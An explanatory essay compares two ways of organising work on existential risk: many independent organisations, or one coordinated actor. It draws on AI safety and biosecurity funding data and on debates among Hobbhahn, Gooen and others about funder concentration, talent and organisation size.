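# Many Independent Organisations or One Coordinated Actor: How Best to Organise Work on Existential Risk

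## What is being compared

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Most people who work on the subject worry about advanced artificial intelligence that escapes human control, engineered pandemics, or nuclear war. They can organise their work through many independent organisations, each with its own approach, or put their money and staff under one authority that pursues many approaches under a single plan. Many real proposals fall somewhere between the two.

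We can't compare the arrangements by their results, because an existential catastrophe happens at most once and nobody would compile statistics afterwards. Until then, every arrangement has the same record of no catastrophes. Suppose one arrangement leaves a yearly risk of 0.1% and another leaves a yearly risk of 0.2%. The probability of avoiding catastrophe for eighty years is about 92% under the first and about 85% under the second. Someone who started with no idea which of the two they lived under would, after eighty years without a catastrophe, have only about 52% confidence that it was the safer one. We also can't test the arrangements side by side, because there is only one world.

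All the evidence is indirect. It consists of formal models, experiments with groups, data on firms and scientific teams, and the history of large efforts whose results people could observe. Much of it comes from settings that allowed a second try, which is a reason for caution.

### Organisations, approaches and funders

"One or many" can apply to organisations, to approaches or to funders, and it is easy to slide between them.

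An approach is a line of attack on a risk that can succeed or fail separately from others. For example, Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, backs a biosecurity plan with four parts, described in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026): protective equipment such as reusable respirators, the hardening of buildings against pathogens, detection systems that can find pathogens nobody specified in advance, and rapid medical countermeasures. These are mostly separate approaches, since a respirator keeps filtering whether or not anyone has a vaccine. But a rapid vaccine helps much less if the detection system misses the outbreak for two months, so counting four approaches somewhat overstates how separate they are.

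An independent organisation is a body that chooses its own work and can continue when another body refuses or collapses. Five legally separate charities that take their instructions from one office count here as one organisation. The office is a coordinated actor, a single authority that decides which approaches people pursue and with what resources. A company or a government programme can also be one.

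Funders are easy to forget because they don't do the work themselves. Their number can differ from the number of organisations, since one funder may pay for fifty organisations, or ten may support the same one. Organisations and approaches combine in four ways if we leave funders aside. The examples in the table all concern pandemic defence.

| | One approach | Many approaches |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | One institute puts everything into vaccines | One institute has four divisions, for respirators, buildings, detection and vaccines (compared) |
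| Many organisations | Four institutes all work on vaccines | Four institutes work on one approach each: respirators, buildings, detection or vaccines (compared) |

The comparison is between a single institute with four divisions and four institutes with one approach each. Both arrangements pursue four approaches, so each has a portfolio, which is a set of approaches judged by their joint result rather than individually.

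People on both sides tend to miss a step in their argument. "Nobody knows what will work, so we should try several things" is a good argument against betting everything on vaccines, but a single institute with four divisions already tries several things. The case for many organisations needs a further premise, for instance that a single authority will in practice back fewer approaches than it claims to, or that its four divisions will share the blind spots of whoever runs them. Likewise, someone who favours a single authority can't just point to the waste of four institutes all making the same vaccine, since nobody is defending that arrangement. They need to show that independent institutes drift towards it when left alone.

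### The terms of a fair comparison

A fair comparison gives both sides the same total money and staff. It is easy to break this rule by comparing an existing organisation with that same organisation plus three new ones, which shows only that more resources achieve more than fewer. A fair comparison would be, for example, between one organisation with $100 million and 400 staff and four organisations with $25 million and 100 staff each. Running costs come out of the same total, so the four organisations pay for four sets of accountants and recruiters, and the large one pays for its extra layers of management.

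Staff need to be counted separately from money in the budget, because more funding does not immediately produce more skilled people. Coefficient Giving described its grantmakers' time as scarce even while its budget grew. In early 2025, it judged that the main bottlenecks in technical AI safety were funding and talent, not a lack of useful research directions.

The way the work is organised may also change the total money and people available. Some donors will not give to a body that already dominates its field, and some researchers would rather not work for one, but a single large programme might attract government money that no small charity could absorb. These effects could be large, but they are better added at the end, as a separate item, because otherwise an argument about organisation turns into an argument about fundraising.

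The measure is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, not output or the number of approaches that succeed. In an invented and extreme example, any one of four approaches would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. Under arrangement A, all four succeed 40% of the time and all four fail the rest of the time, an average of 1.6 successes. Under arrangement B, exactly one succeeds 90% of the time and none does otherwise, an average of 0.9. Arrangement A produces nearly twice as many successes but leaves a 60% chance of catastrophe, against 10% for B. Whether one success is enough depends on the risk. If ten laboratories hold a dangerous pathogen, all ten have to contain it.

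Much of the disagreement is about the size of a few effects. Duplication is repeated work that adds less than the same effort would add elsewhere, so a second team that checks an important result may not count as duplication. Coordination cost is the time, money and speed lost in getting separate people or groups to work together, and a single organisation also incurs it between its departments. Correlated failure is the tendency of several approaches or organisations to fail in the same circumstances.

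Reducing duplication often means spending more time and money on coordination. Founders Pledge, a charity that channels donations from entrepreneurs, supports unofficial talks between the United States, China and Russia on nuclear stability and emerging threats. In 2025 it also paid for new coordination infrastructure to prevent duplication in this sort of diplomacy. The value of that spending depends on how much these efforts would have overlapped without it, which is hard to know from outside.

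The standard worry about a single authority is that it is a single point of failure, a part whose failure brings down the whole. With many independent organisations, a standard worry is the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful act to happen when any one of several well-meaning actors can do it alone.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

By a rough count in September 2025, about 70 groups worked on technical AI safety, with some 620 full-time staff, and about 45 worked on AI policy, governance and advocacy, with some 490. A few names appear on both lists. The total was around 1,100 people, up from about 400 in 2022. More than half of the technical groups had five people or fewer, and several had only one. Since 2010, the number of technical organisations has grown by about 24% a year and their staff by about 21%, so the field has expanded more by adding groups than by enlarging them.

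These figures are rough because they include some broad institutes where only a fraction of the staff work on severe risks, and leave out many academics who do relevant work under another label. A looser count from 2026 gives more than 200 organisations.

The part of biosecurity relevant here is much smaller. As of 2026, about 160 people worldwide work full-time on biological risks that could threaten humanity's survival. Only about ten of them work full-time on mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that would probably evade many immune defences. The wider field of pandemic preparedness is far larger, but *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that relatively few people in it work specifically on catastrophic risks and engineered pandemics.

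No comparable headcount seems to exist for nuclear risk, so funding has to serve as a guide. Philanthropic funding for nuclear security was about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder in the field, has made over 620 grants worth about $180 million since 1983. In April 2025, Carnegie and a group of other funders started a pooled effort (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025).

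The pool's first open call drew nearly 500 applications. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), the members chose twelve projects and gave them $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the pool could fund about 8% of that amount. Eleven of the twelve projects drew on more than one funder, a small example of how formally separate funders can still choose together.

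Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by a small grantmaking platform, puts Coefficient's 2025 grants at $409 million, or 72% of the roughly $566 million total for all funders with a 2025 figure. Longview, an adviser to large donors, comes next with $60 million.

The 72% needs qualification. About $85 million of Coefficient's figure comes from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, while some of its AI grants are missing from the public database. The list also covers only philanthropy, apart from a few side notes. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the safety teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta made up more than a fifth of the technical staff in the 2025 count, and they do not depend on grants.

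Coefficient's share may also be falling. For 2026 it plans to give $1 billion across all catastrophic risks, while the other funders on Manifund's list expect to give a total of about $850 million, which would reduce Coefficient's share to roughly half. But many of the other funders' figures are targets. The largest newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, accounts for an estimated $250 million, and by 1 November 2026 it had not published a list of its grants in this area, which it calls AI resilience.

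Counting funders by name also overstates how many separate sources of money there are. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Manifund, Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform. BlueDot Impact, which now makes its own grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025.

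An independent organisation chooses its own work and can continue if a funder refuses to support it. A research group with one main funder may meet only the first condition, which makes it only partly independent. Nuclear security organisations with separate programmes had to plan for losing the same money at the same time when the MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest private funders, announced in June 2021 that it would leave after a last $30 million project. Toma (2022) put the resulting gap at about $5 million a year, beginning after 2023.

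The more a dominant funder steers its grantees, the closer it comes to being a coordinated actor, though people disagree about how much the concentration of funding matters. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that the funder has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its bets. Its technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025, worth $157 million, up from $46 million the year before. Berger also warns against slotting grantees into the funder's own vision "almost like subcontractors". But he praises colleagues who take responsibility for a whole problem, including Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the biosecurity work and its four-part plan. In that field, which has about 160 people worldwide, a funder with its own plan may be fairly close to a coordinated actor.

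## The case for many independent organisations

People who want a less concentrated field want different things. Some want more research organisations, because they think talented people are going to waste. Others want more funders, because so many organisations depend on a single one. Some also worry that people in the field think too much alike, which more organisations and funders would not necessarily fix. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

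### More organisations

Marius Hobbhahn made the argument for more organisations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after he had founded Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It has four premises:

1. Far more people could do useful AI safety work than existing organisations have room for.
2. Those organisations cannot grow fast enough to take them in.
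3. Most of the people left out will contribute little on their own, because few can afford the risk of independent research.
4. New organisations could employ many of them, and the ones that fail would cost little.

Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places. The low figure covers people who could contribute within about a month of starting, and the high figure adds those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He admitted that he had no solid method and based the guess on seven impressions. He had read Apollo's own applications, and had seen good people fail to get into two sets of training programmes and several leading laboratories. He also knew programme graduates who couldn't find jobs and machine learning engineers who wanted to switch fields, and had talked to others who were hiring.

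These impressions overlap because the same person often applies to several places. Suppose 200 people each apply to ten organisations, and 100 of them get one offer each. The organisations send 1,900 rejections, although only 100 people end up without a job.

Better numbers exist now, though they measure something slightly different. In the comments under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS, one of the training programmes Hobbhahn had in mind, says that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, puts the acceptance rate of many research fellowships below 3%. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026, around twice the number of people who worked in the whole field in late 2025.

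A low acceptance rate supports Hobbhahn less strongly than it seems to, because it reflects how many people applied rather than how many could do the work. Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that places are not the only limit.

His claim that existing organisations could not grow fast enough depended on his estimate of how much growth the field needed, which he called speculative. If making AI safe is about as hard as building the atomic bomb (130,000 people) or reaching the Moon (400,000), a field of 100 to 500 people has to grow roughly a thousandfold. He thought existing organisations could grow tenfold every four years but probably not every two, and he wanted the faster rate because he expected transformative AI relatively soon. At the pace the field grew between 2022 and 2025, a tenfold increase takes almost seven years.

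New organisations supplied much of the growth. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 30 technical groups that started in 2023 or later, and they employ about 240 of the roughly 620 technical staff. Fifty of the 240 work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which is not the kind of start-up Hobbhahn was asking for. The staff numbers are estimates from websites, and a member of one listed group replied that it had about 18 technical staff, not 10. Nobody knows how many of these people would have found work in the field anyway.

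Older organisations may also have more room to grow than they seemed to have in 2023. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, had recently decided to shrink at that time, but is now undergoing its largest expansion. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's staff have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity. So a lack of money was probably part of what seemed to limit organisations' growth.

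A critic of Kidd's post objected more bluntly that anyone who only wants to enlarge the field can work for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb many people. The critic thinks doing so would often be harmful, but also wants more new organisations, provided their founders understand the problem well.

Others had told Hobbhahn that the field lacked good research agendas, not organisations. He answered that people learn to lead research by leading it. A new group could spend its first year repeating other people's experiments, extending their agendas or taking on projects that established groups want to outsource. That seems a reasonable way to train people, but a new organisation may not add a new approach for some time, so his argument is for more capacity and only indirectly for more variety.

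He responded similarly to the shortage of mentors, arguing that juniors become senior over time, that some newcomers had managed people elsewhere, and that many capable mentors worked at large laboratories where they had little reason to teach beginners. Three years later, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* still describes experienced researchers as scarce, and research managers as particularly hard to find. New groups give people somewhere to become senior, but that takes years, and meanwhile the groups compete for the same few experienced people. Hobbhahn had also stopped worrying about finding operations staff, which now looks too optimistic, since they are among the hardest staff to hire and every new organisation needs them.

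Hobbhahn thought that little would be lost even if more than half of the new organisations failed, since most of their staff would otherwise have been outside the field and could move to another group afterwards. That may be right for junior researchers, but it is less convincing for an experienced manager who spends two years on a project that closes.

Some organisations also make the risk worse. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gave OpenAI a large early grant, and OpenAI became one of the main AI developers. Hobbhahn replied that a group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models near the frontier, and that funders could choose leaders with a record of caring about safety. But a small company can speed up AI without training a large model, for instance by selling training environments to the companies that do. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups from AI safety,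 compared with about 150 organisations he considered helpful. That count depends on his judgement of what helps, and one harmful organisation the size of OpenAI could outweigh all 150.

The biggest change since 2023 is in the funding available for new organisations. Hobbhahn suggested a starter package of $250,000 to $500,000 for five people for six months. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy replied under his post that she was the only person there who worked mainly on technical AI safety grants, and that the funder set a higher bar for founding an organisation than for supporting the same person in other ways. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, runs a public call for founders, described in *Project Tailwind*. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists sums from $200,000 to more than $200 million. However, Coefficient tells applicants that an existing organisation is sometimes the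 better home for a project, for example when the work depends on scale or established relationships.

The one funder that can act alone on Hobbhahn's view has therefore largely accepted it. But that funder also increasingly decides which organisations are created. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a member of its staff describes how they identify a gap, outline a project to fill it and then look for a founder. Such an organisation may later become fully independent, even though the idea for it came from its funder.

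### More funders

In 2026 an adviser to wealthy donors asked readers whether they would prefer one Coefficient Giving at twice its present size or two at its present size, with the same total money either way. The adviser prefers two, and considers the choice urgent because new wealth from AI companies may bring $37 billion or more into philanthropy.

He considers funding too concentrated when no other funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the present one withdrew. He believes this is often true in AI safety and several other fields, though he does not say how many grantees are in that position. He argues that five harms follow.

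The most immediate problem is dependence on Coefficient. A single programme officer, deciding under uncertainty, can determine whether an organisation survives, and the adviser has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. Coefficient's attempts to work faster may make the problem worse, because a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

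A dominant funder's blind spots are also hard for others to correct. The adviser thinks that several clever people in different organisations will hedge against their own mistakes better than the same people in one office. The case for two funders over one large funder with good internal debate depends on this guess. Coefficient does hedge internally, with one team planning for transformative AI within the next few years and others working across a range of dates.

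A discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* shows what a second funder can and can't do. A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million, and asked why Coefficient had unspent money. A Coefficient employee replied that good organisations could be waiting in its queue, trying to diversify their funders, or unable to use more money as effectively as Coefficient required. A second funder is plainly useful in the first two cases. But the employee also had unfavourable information about some grantees, and wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have decided differently.

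The adviser's fear of a single point of failure comes from experience. The FTX Future Fund began making large grants for existential risk work in 2022, with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When the exchange went bankrupt that November, the fund collapsed too, and grantees lost money it had promised them. Cotra started making grants at Open Philanthropy the same month and spent her first few months working full-time on applicants affected by the collapse. FTX had supplied only a fairly small part of the field's money, so losing Coefficient would be far worse.

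The Future Fund, though, was itself a new large funder alongside Open Philanthropy, and it was the one that failed. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of collapsing over ten years, independently of the others. With one funder, there is a 5% chance of losing everything. With two funders of half the size, that chance falls to 0.25%, but there is a 9.5% chance of losing half. The average loss is 5% either way, so a second funder makes losing everything less likely without reducing the expected loss. It protects less if the funders tend to fail together, which is a real possibility when much of the new money comes from shares in a few AI companies.

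Having one body make grants of every size is also harmful, because a $100,000 grant to a new group and a $100 million grant to an established one need different checks, timetables and attitudes to risk. Small organisations report long delays while their money runs out. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after its first conversation with the founder, but he had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. An unknown group with a modest idea may wait longer. Still, this is an argument for specialised funders, such as one for new groups and another for large expansions, rather than for a second funder like Coefficient, which would have the same problem.

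The last of the five is control over what people consider. A dominant funder decides which problems and organisations to examine, and smaller funders tend to follow. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, described this in a 2023 comment on Hobbhahn's post. His impression was that many other funders either lacked the technical knowledge to assess AI safety projects or were unwilling to fund what Open Philanthropy had not. He thought they instead saved their money, took cues from Open Philanthropy or funded obviously safe projects. If he was right, there were already several funders but little independent judgement among them.

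### How fast a funder can grow

The adviser also doubts that the existing funders could spend the new money in time. In 2025 Coefficient gave over $1 billion, while GiveWell, which mostly directs donations to global health programmes, gave $418 million. As a very rough rule, he does not believe a large organisation can more than double its grants in a year, which would limit the two funders to about $2.8 billion in 2026. He thinks either is unlikely to grow fivefold in two years.

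The early figures do not fit this rule well. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts grants of around $1 billion for the year, about 2.4 times the 2025 total. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year, about six times the 2024 figure. However, these commitments cover only part of the organisation's work, and some will take two or three years to pay out.

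Both funders grew partly by changing what they fund. GiveWell's research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years, but GiveWell also lowered its cost-effectiveness threshold from eight times its benchmark to six, which may add $90 million of grants in 2026. Coefficient made most of its largest catastrophic-risk grants, those above $20 million, in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Coefficient says staff time is still the main limit on its work. Large grants use that time efficiently, which may leave even less of it for small ones.

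The adviser says that if the two funders keep growing this fast, the money will get spent but funding will be more concentrated. He also points out that GiveWell is not much of a counterweight to Coefficient. The new $1 billion commitment supports this point, since it roughly equals everything GiveWell expects to give in 2026. A commenter on *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026) suggested that GiveWell's other donors support smaller funders this year instead. Another objected that GiveWell's total isn't fixed, so it could give more if those donors stayed.

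Coefficient Giving is now helping to create other funders, at least in global health. Its *Request for Proposals* for "Launchpad Funds" promises at least 13 grants to new or growing funds that could each distribute $100 million or more. But Coefficient is unlikely to support a fund that directly overlaps with its own. That rules out much of what the adviser wants, which is a peer that will sometimes back a project Coefficient narrowly rejected.

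More donors do not necessarily mean more people making the decisions. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of its main backers, more than twice as much as the year before. It also advises dozens of other AI safety funders. Having more donors spreads the financial risk, but does little about blind spots if they all take the same advice.

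The adviser concedes that new funders would have drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are rare, so new funders may simply poach them from existing ones. AI safety has only a few dozen worldwide, and Coefficient routinely hires fewer than it planned to. New funders would probably choose worse grants at first, lose some economies of scale and sometimes accidentally fund the same project twice. They might also hire people with the same views, though he thinks they could recruit more widely, for example from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs.

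The danger he takes most seriously is that a harmful project will find one enthusiastic backer among many funders, a case of the unilateralist's curse. He proposes a handful of large, professional funders, probably fewer than fifteen, who compare notes. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the independence that made having several funders attractive. The more they defer to each other, the less likely anyone is to back a good project that the others have misjudged.

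The adviser declares a conflict of interest because he runs an advisory firm for donors and a small global health fund, both of which could gain if donors spread their money. Hobbhahn and Kidd make similar declarations as founders. Their views are still worth considering, since people who have started an organisation often know most about starting one, but the parts of the case that rest on their impressions, such as the size of the talent gap, should be treated with care.

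### More ways of thinking

All these organisations and funders could still make the same mistakes. Some people have long worried about this in AI safety, where many newcomers learned the subject from the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the first writers on the danger. People in the field were often reluctant to debate anyone who had not read them. Those who worry fear that researchers who start from the same ideas will miss the same things, especially in a young subject with few testable facts.

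Critics have argued that some early writing argued for a jump from human-level AI to something far more capable, but only assumed that human-level AI would itself arrive suddenly. That assumption made a sudden catastrophe look more likely than the argument justified. Someone who had learned the subject another way might have noticed the assumption sooner.

This argument has good replies. Most fields expect newcomers to know the basic literature, because otherwise everyone wastes time on old errors. Some AI safety researchers also came from other backgrounds, such as numerical computing, and many leading ones accept only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote. Both sides rely on impressions to judge how much the early writing still shapes the field.

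Even if the worry is justified, the field does not necessarily need more organisations. A single organisation can recruit people from many backgrounds, and adding organisations does not increase variety if they all recruit from the same one. MATS reports that 10% of the people who went through its programme before 2025 founded an AI safety organisation, so many of the founders of these separate organisations had the same training.

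The 2025 list of technical groups, in which each group has one label for its kind of work, allows a rough check on whether new organisations bring new approaches. Of the 30 groups that started in 2023 or later, seven have a label that no older group has, including three that evaluate AI systems for dangerous abilities. The other 23 joined existing lines of work, including seven that do interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

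These labels are crude, since two interpretability groups may use quite different methods. They can also make an approach look newer than it is. METR, one of the three evaluation groups, began as a team inside the older Alignment Research Center.

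## The case for one coordinated actor, or a few large ones

METR started inside another organisation, and people who favour larger bodies would like to see this more often. They think many new projects could begin as teams within an existing organisation, and that some should stay there. Their argument, taken to its limit, supports having a single actor run everything, though most of them want less centralisation than that.

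### The planner's argument

A planner who knew how much good another million dollars would do in every approach to every risk would move money from approaches where it did less good to those where it did more. Each extra million spent on an approach usually does less good than the one before, so these moves would gradually close the gap, and the planner would stop when the last million did equal good everywhere.

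In an invented example, four approaches share $100 million. An approach that receives x million dollars produces a benefit of a√x, where a measures how promising the approach is: 4 for detection systems, 2 for respirators, 2 for buildings and 1 for vaccines. If each gets $25 million, the total benefit is 45. If a planner instead gives detection $64 million, respirators and buildings $16 million each, and vaccines $4 million, the total rises to 50.

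The gain depends on what the planner knows. A planner that confuses the best approach with the worst, and so gives detection $4 million and vaccines $64 million, gets a total of only 32. If the planner makes no other kind of mistake, it has to be right about 72% of the time to match the equal split on average.

The planner also pays set-up costs only once. If each organisation costs $2 million to set up, a $100 million budget leaves $98 million for the work of one organisation or $92 million for the work of four.

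The most ambitious step in the argument is that a single actor could copy whatever is good about independent organisations, and so should never do worse than they do. If four teams with different leaders do better work than one big team, the single actor can create four teams and leave them alone, but still step in when two of them do the same thing.

A large funder can get some of these benefits by moving money between independent organisations, without merging them. But much of the practical case is about staff, whom the funder can't move.

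### Gooen's case against very small organisations

Gooen (2023) made this practical case in detail in *Downsides of Small Organizations in EA*. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and it has produced many organisations that work on existential risk. Ozzie Gooen ran one of its smallest, a two-person research group called QURI. He thought the movement was unusual in combining very few funders, who had similar views, with many small organisations. He would have found the wish for many organisations easier to understand if the funders had been more varied.

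Nobody has the authority to pull people out of several small organisations for an urgent project. The organisations' leaders are especially hard to move because they often hold the relationships with funders. An employee who wants to try another team for a few months usually has to resign and apply for a new job, which can take two to six months or longer. Gooen contrasts this with Amazon, where Jeff Bezos could quickly put the right people on Amazon Prime, whose first version took less than two months.

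A commenter on his post suggested a way to judge when people should pool their effort on one plan. Suppose every step of a plan has to succeed, and pooling raises the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% (illustrative numbers). With five steps, the pooled plan has a 59% chance of working, while four separate plans that fail independently have an 80% chance that at least one works. With twenty steps, the chances are 12% for the pooled plan and less than 5% for the four separate plans together. So pooling looks better for long plans. A single authority can choose either arrangement, whereas four independent organisations can't easily combine their staff even when they should.

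Gooen also distrusts charity boards. In a large organisation, most of the supervision is done by full-time managers who answer to someone and may get training. Board members usually do the job on the side, often without pay, and nobody supervises them. The team they are supposed to oversee typically chooses them. He thinks people who dislike middle management and set up small organisations have passed its work to boards and funders rather than removing it.

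The quality of administration suffers too. Gooen spent months on tasks such as finding accountants and setting up QURI's payments. QURI later became a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a larger research organisation that takes over some of this work. Gooen was pleased with the arrangement, but it provided only part of what a large organisation could, and Rethink Priorities had limited room for other projects.

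His last complaint is that failing projects linger. A large organisation can end a project and move its best people to other work. A small charity with a single mission usually has to close and dismiss everyone if it ends its project, so its people become good at finding reasons to continue. Funders make this worse by politely suggesting that a rejected group try elsewhere. The group may then wait two to six months for each answer and go through another round or two, with just enough money to keep a minimal version of itself running.

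This account is believable, but Gooen gives no figures on how often either kind of organisation closes weak projects. The head of Rethink Priorities, who generally favours bigger organisations, guessed that small ones may be able to shut down with less politics.

### Start-ups and variety

Gooen disputes the common argument that small organisations are more efficient because start-ups are. He says that start-ups only feel faster, and that most of their work ends in failure or serves a tiny market. He points out that all the companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, had grown to a combined value of about $600 billion since 2005, while Apple alone went from $30 billion to $2.7 trillion.

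Ben West replied that percentage growth is the better measure. Airbnb was worth $1.8 million when Y Combinator invested and $83 billion in 2023, about a 46,000-fold increase, compared with 90-fold for Apple. Neither comparison settles much, because both men picked a famous winner and neither counted the staff, which a claim about the efficient use of talent requires. West agreed that start-ups are not far more efficient than large companies, but thought they might be slightly more efficient.

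Another commenter quoted a 2023 paper by Akcigit and Goldschlag on inventors who change jobs. Those who joined an established firm earned 12.6% more than those who joined a young one, but their innovative output fell by 6% to 11%. Gooen was suspicious of this result. If decentralisation made people so much more productive, he asked, why wouldn't large firms reorganise themselves? He also thought an invention inside a large firm might reach more people later. His question relies on the copying step in the planner's argument, so it can't count as separate support for that argument. Large firms may have noticed the problem and been unable to fix it.

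Gooen argues that more diverse projects don't require more organisations. Corporate research divisions often have a lot of freedom. He had heard that Convergent Research, which creates temporary institutes for particular scientific problems, in effect runs them as projects within a larger organisation and gives them legal and administrative support. These examples don't show that a typical director will protect even projects that he or she thinks are mistaken.

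Funders might also back many small groups to find out which ones should grow. Gooen considered this a legitimate strategy but saw little sign that funders were following it. They would have to announce the plan, encourage the promising groups to expand and quickly stop supporting the others. Coefficient Giving's recent grants for large expansions look closer to what he wanted, at least for the groups that succeed.

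### Jobs that experienced people would take

Another member of the movement made a similar case in 2023 but focused more on working conditions. He thought most of the opportunities were in projects of one or two people, who often had grants instead of salaries and lacked a manager, health insurance or colleagues to discuss ideas with. They could spend much of their first year on administration and on raising money for the second. Each small project also repeats administrative work that a larger organisation would do once.

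He worried that these conditions select for people who tolerate risk and drive away experienced professionals who would happily do the same work in a larger organisation. Someone who gave career advice had also noticed that students would often try a project with little support, while people who had spent ten years in structured jobs with reliable pay seldom would. Several others pointed out that it is much easier to take an insecure job with no parental leave if you already have money.

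The manager of a small Australian organisation gave an example in a comment on Gooen's post. If ten organisations each receive a grant to hire one researcher on a six-month contract, an illness or resignation can leave a piece of work unfinished. One organisation with all ten grants could employ five or six people for a year and reassign the work when someone leaves.

A commenter, Jason, objected that funders could fix much of this by giving small organisations longer grants. The head of Rethink Priorities agreed that funding was the place to start. In his experience, funders liked to bet on young organisations, and most would not commit to several years of funding, so a larger body could receive $1 million one year without knowing whether it would get anything the next. Jason feared that if small groups merged but still depended on short grants, they could end up with "the worst of both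 worlds". That seems right, and it means much of the promised security also depends on funders changing their behaviour.

Jason also thought small organisations were safer employers in one respect. Two people with a grant for this year and six more months of reserves know roughly how long their jobs are funded, while a large organisation can decide at any time that their project no longer matters. Gooen was not persuaded, saying that the last three to eight months of a grant can be stressful and that he could think of few people who had lost their jobs at the larger organisations he knew.

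Some people in small projects don't want a bigger employer. An AI safety organiser said she had plenty of colleagues in other projects, could get administrative help from specialist organisations, and did not want a boss. She thought people who can start something without asking permission get far more done, though she admitted this was an impression she couldn't easily argue for.

### What a team inside a large body may lack

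The planner's argument works only if a team inside a large body can have the advantages of an independent organisation. Such a team may lack the motivation that founders have. Joel Tan, who works at CEARCH, a small research charity, wrote that founders and early employees work much harder because they feel the organisation is theirs. Gooen replied that it depends on the alternative. He would be less motivated inside a mediocre organisation, but he had liked running QURI's early work from a research institute at Oxford and had found the work lonely since. Both were mostly describing their own experience, and people who start organisations are probably more attached to ownership than the average researcher.

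Large bodies also tend to be cautious, because they have more to lose. A researcher who used to work at Rethink Priorities felt less free to publish rough or controversial ideas as it grew. Every claim went through more checks than he thought worthwhile, even in articles on topics he considered unpromising, and some preliminary findings were never published. He also found it harder to say that work on wild animal welfare was not very promising, because the organisation received money for it. This is a serious drawback for work on existential risk, since a large body may be slowest to publish doubts about its own main programme. But Gooen asked whether funders should respond by creating small organisations or by improving the large ones, and some of these rules could probably change. Caution is also useful when a careless publication could do harm.

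Legal risk is harder to separate within one body. Effective Ventures was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and other projects. Because these separate projects shared the same legal liability, the collapse of FTX caused trouble even for those whose only connection with FTX was through Effective Ventures. The difficulty was this shared liability rather than the organisation's size. Gooen reasonably would not conclude that Effective Ventures had been too big, since he guessed that it had about 100 employees, compared with around 1,600 at the Gates Foundation.

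Effective Ventures broke up soon afterwards. Robinson (2023) reported in *EV updates* that Effective Ventures' British and American arms had paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. *EV updates* also set out a plan for the sponsored projects to become independent. According to a comment on *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”*, Effective Ventures staff helped Giving What We Can and others set up their own governance and operations during the move.

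One observer thought the projects ran so independently that they gained little from sharing a legal entity. Their legal risks also differed so much that some had to be too cautious or others had to take on too much risk. A part-time volunteer board could not sensibly oversee so many projects, each with its own chief executive. Gooen had made the same complaint about small charities, but here it applied to an umbrella organisation, so a merger doesn't necessarily replace weak boards with good managers.

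A large body can reduce these dangers by separating its projects' money, but the more independence it guarantees them, the less it can move resources between them. Jason imagined twenty tiny organisations merging into one. Each project keeps 75% of its funding and puts the rest towards shared costs such as lawyers and managers. The director of the merged body then has almost no money to move, and can reassign staff only if another project has the funds to pay them. This is probably the most damaging objection to the pure argument, because the planner was supposed to both leave teams alone and move resources freely between them.

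Growth may also make it harder for an organisation to notice its mistakes. A commenter quoted an essay on middle management, which argued that each stage of growth brings slightly less contact with reality and more reason to make results look good. Existential-risk work seems especially vulnerable to this because it gets so little feedback from events. Gooen replied that he wasn't asking anyone to hire many more people, only to organise the existing ones better. But larger organisations would still add layers of management, even if the total number of people stayed the same.

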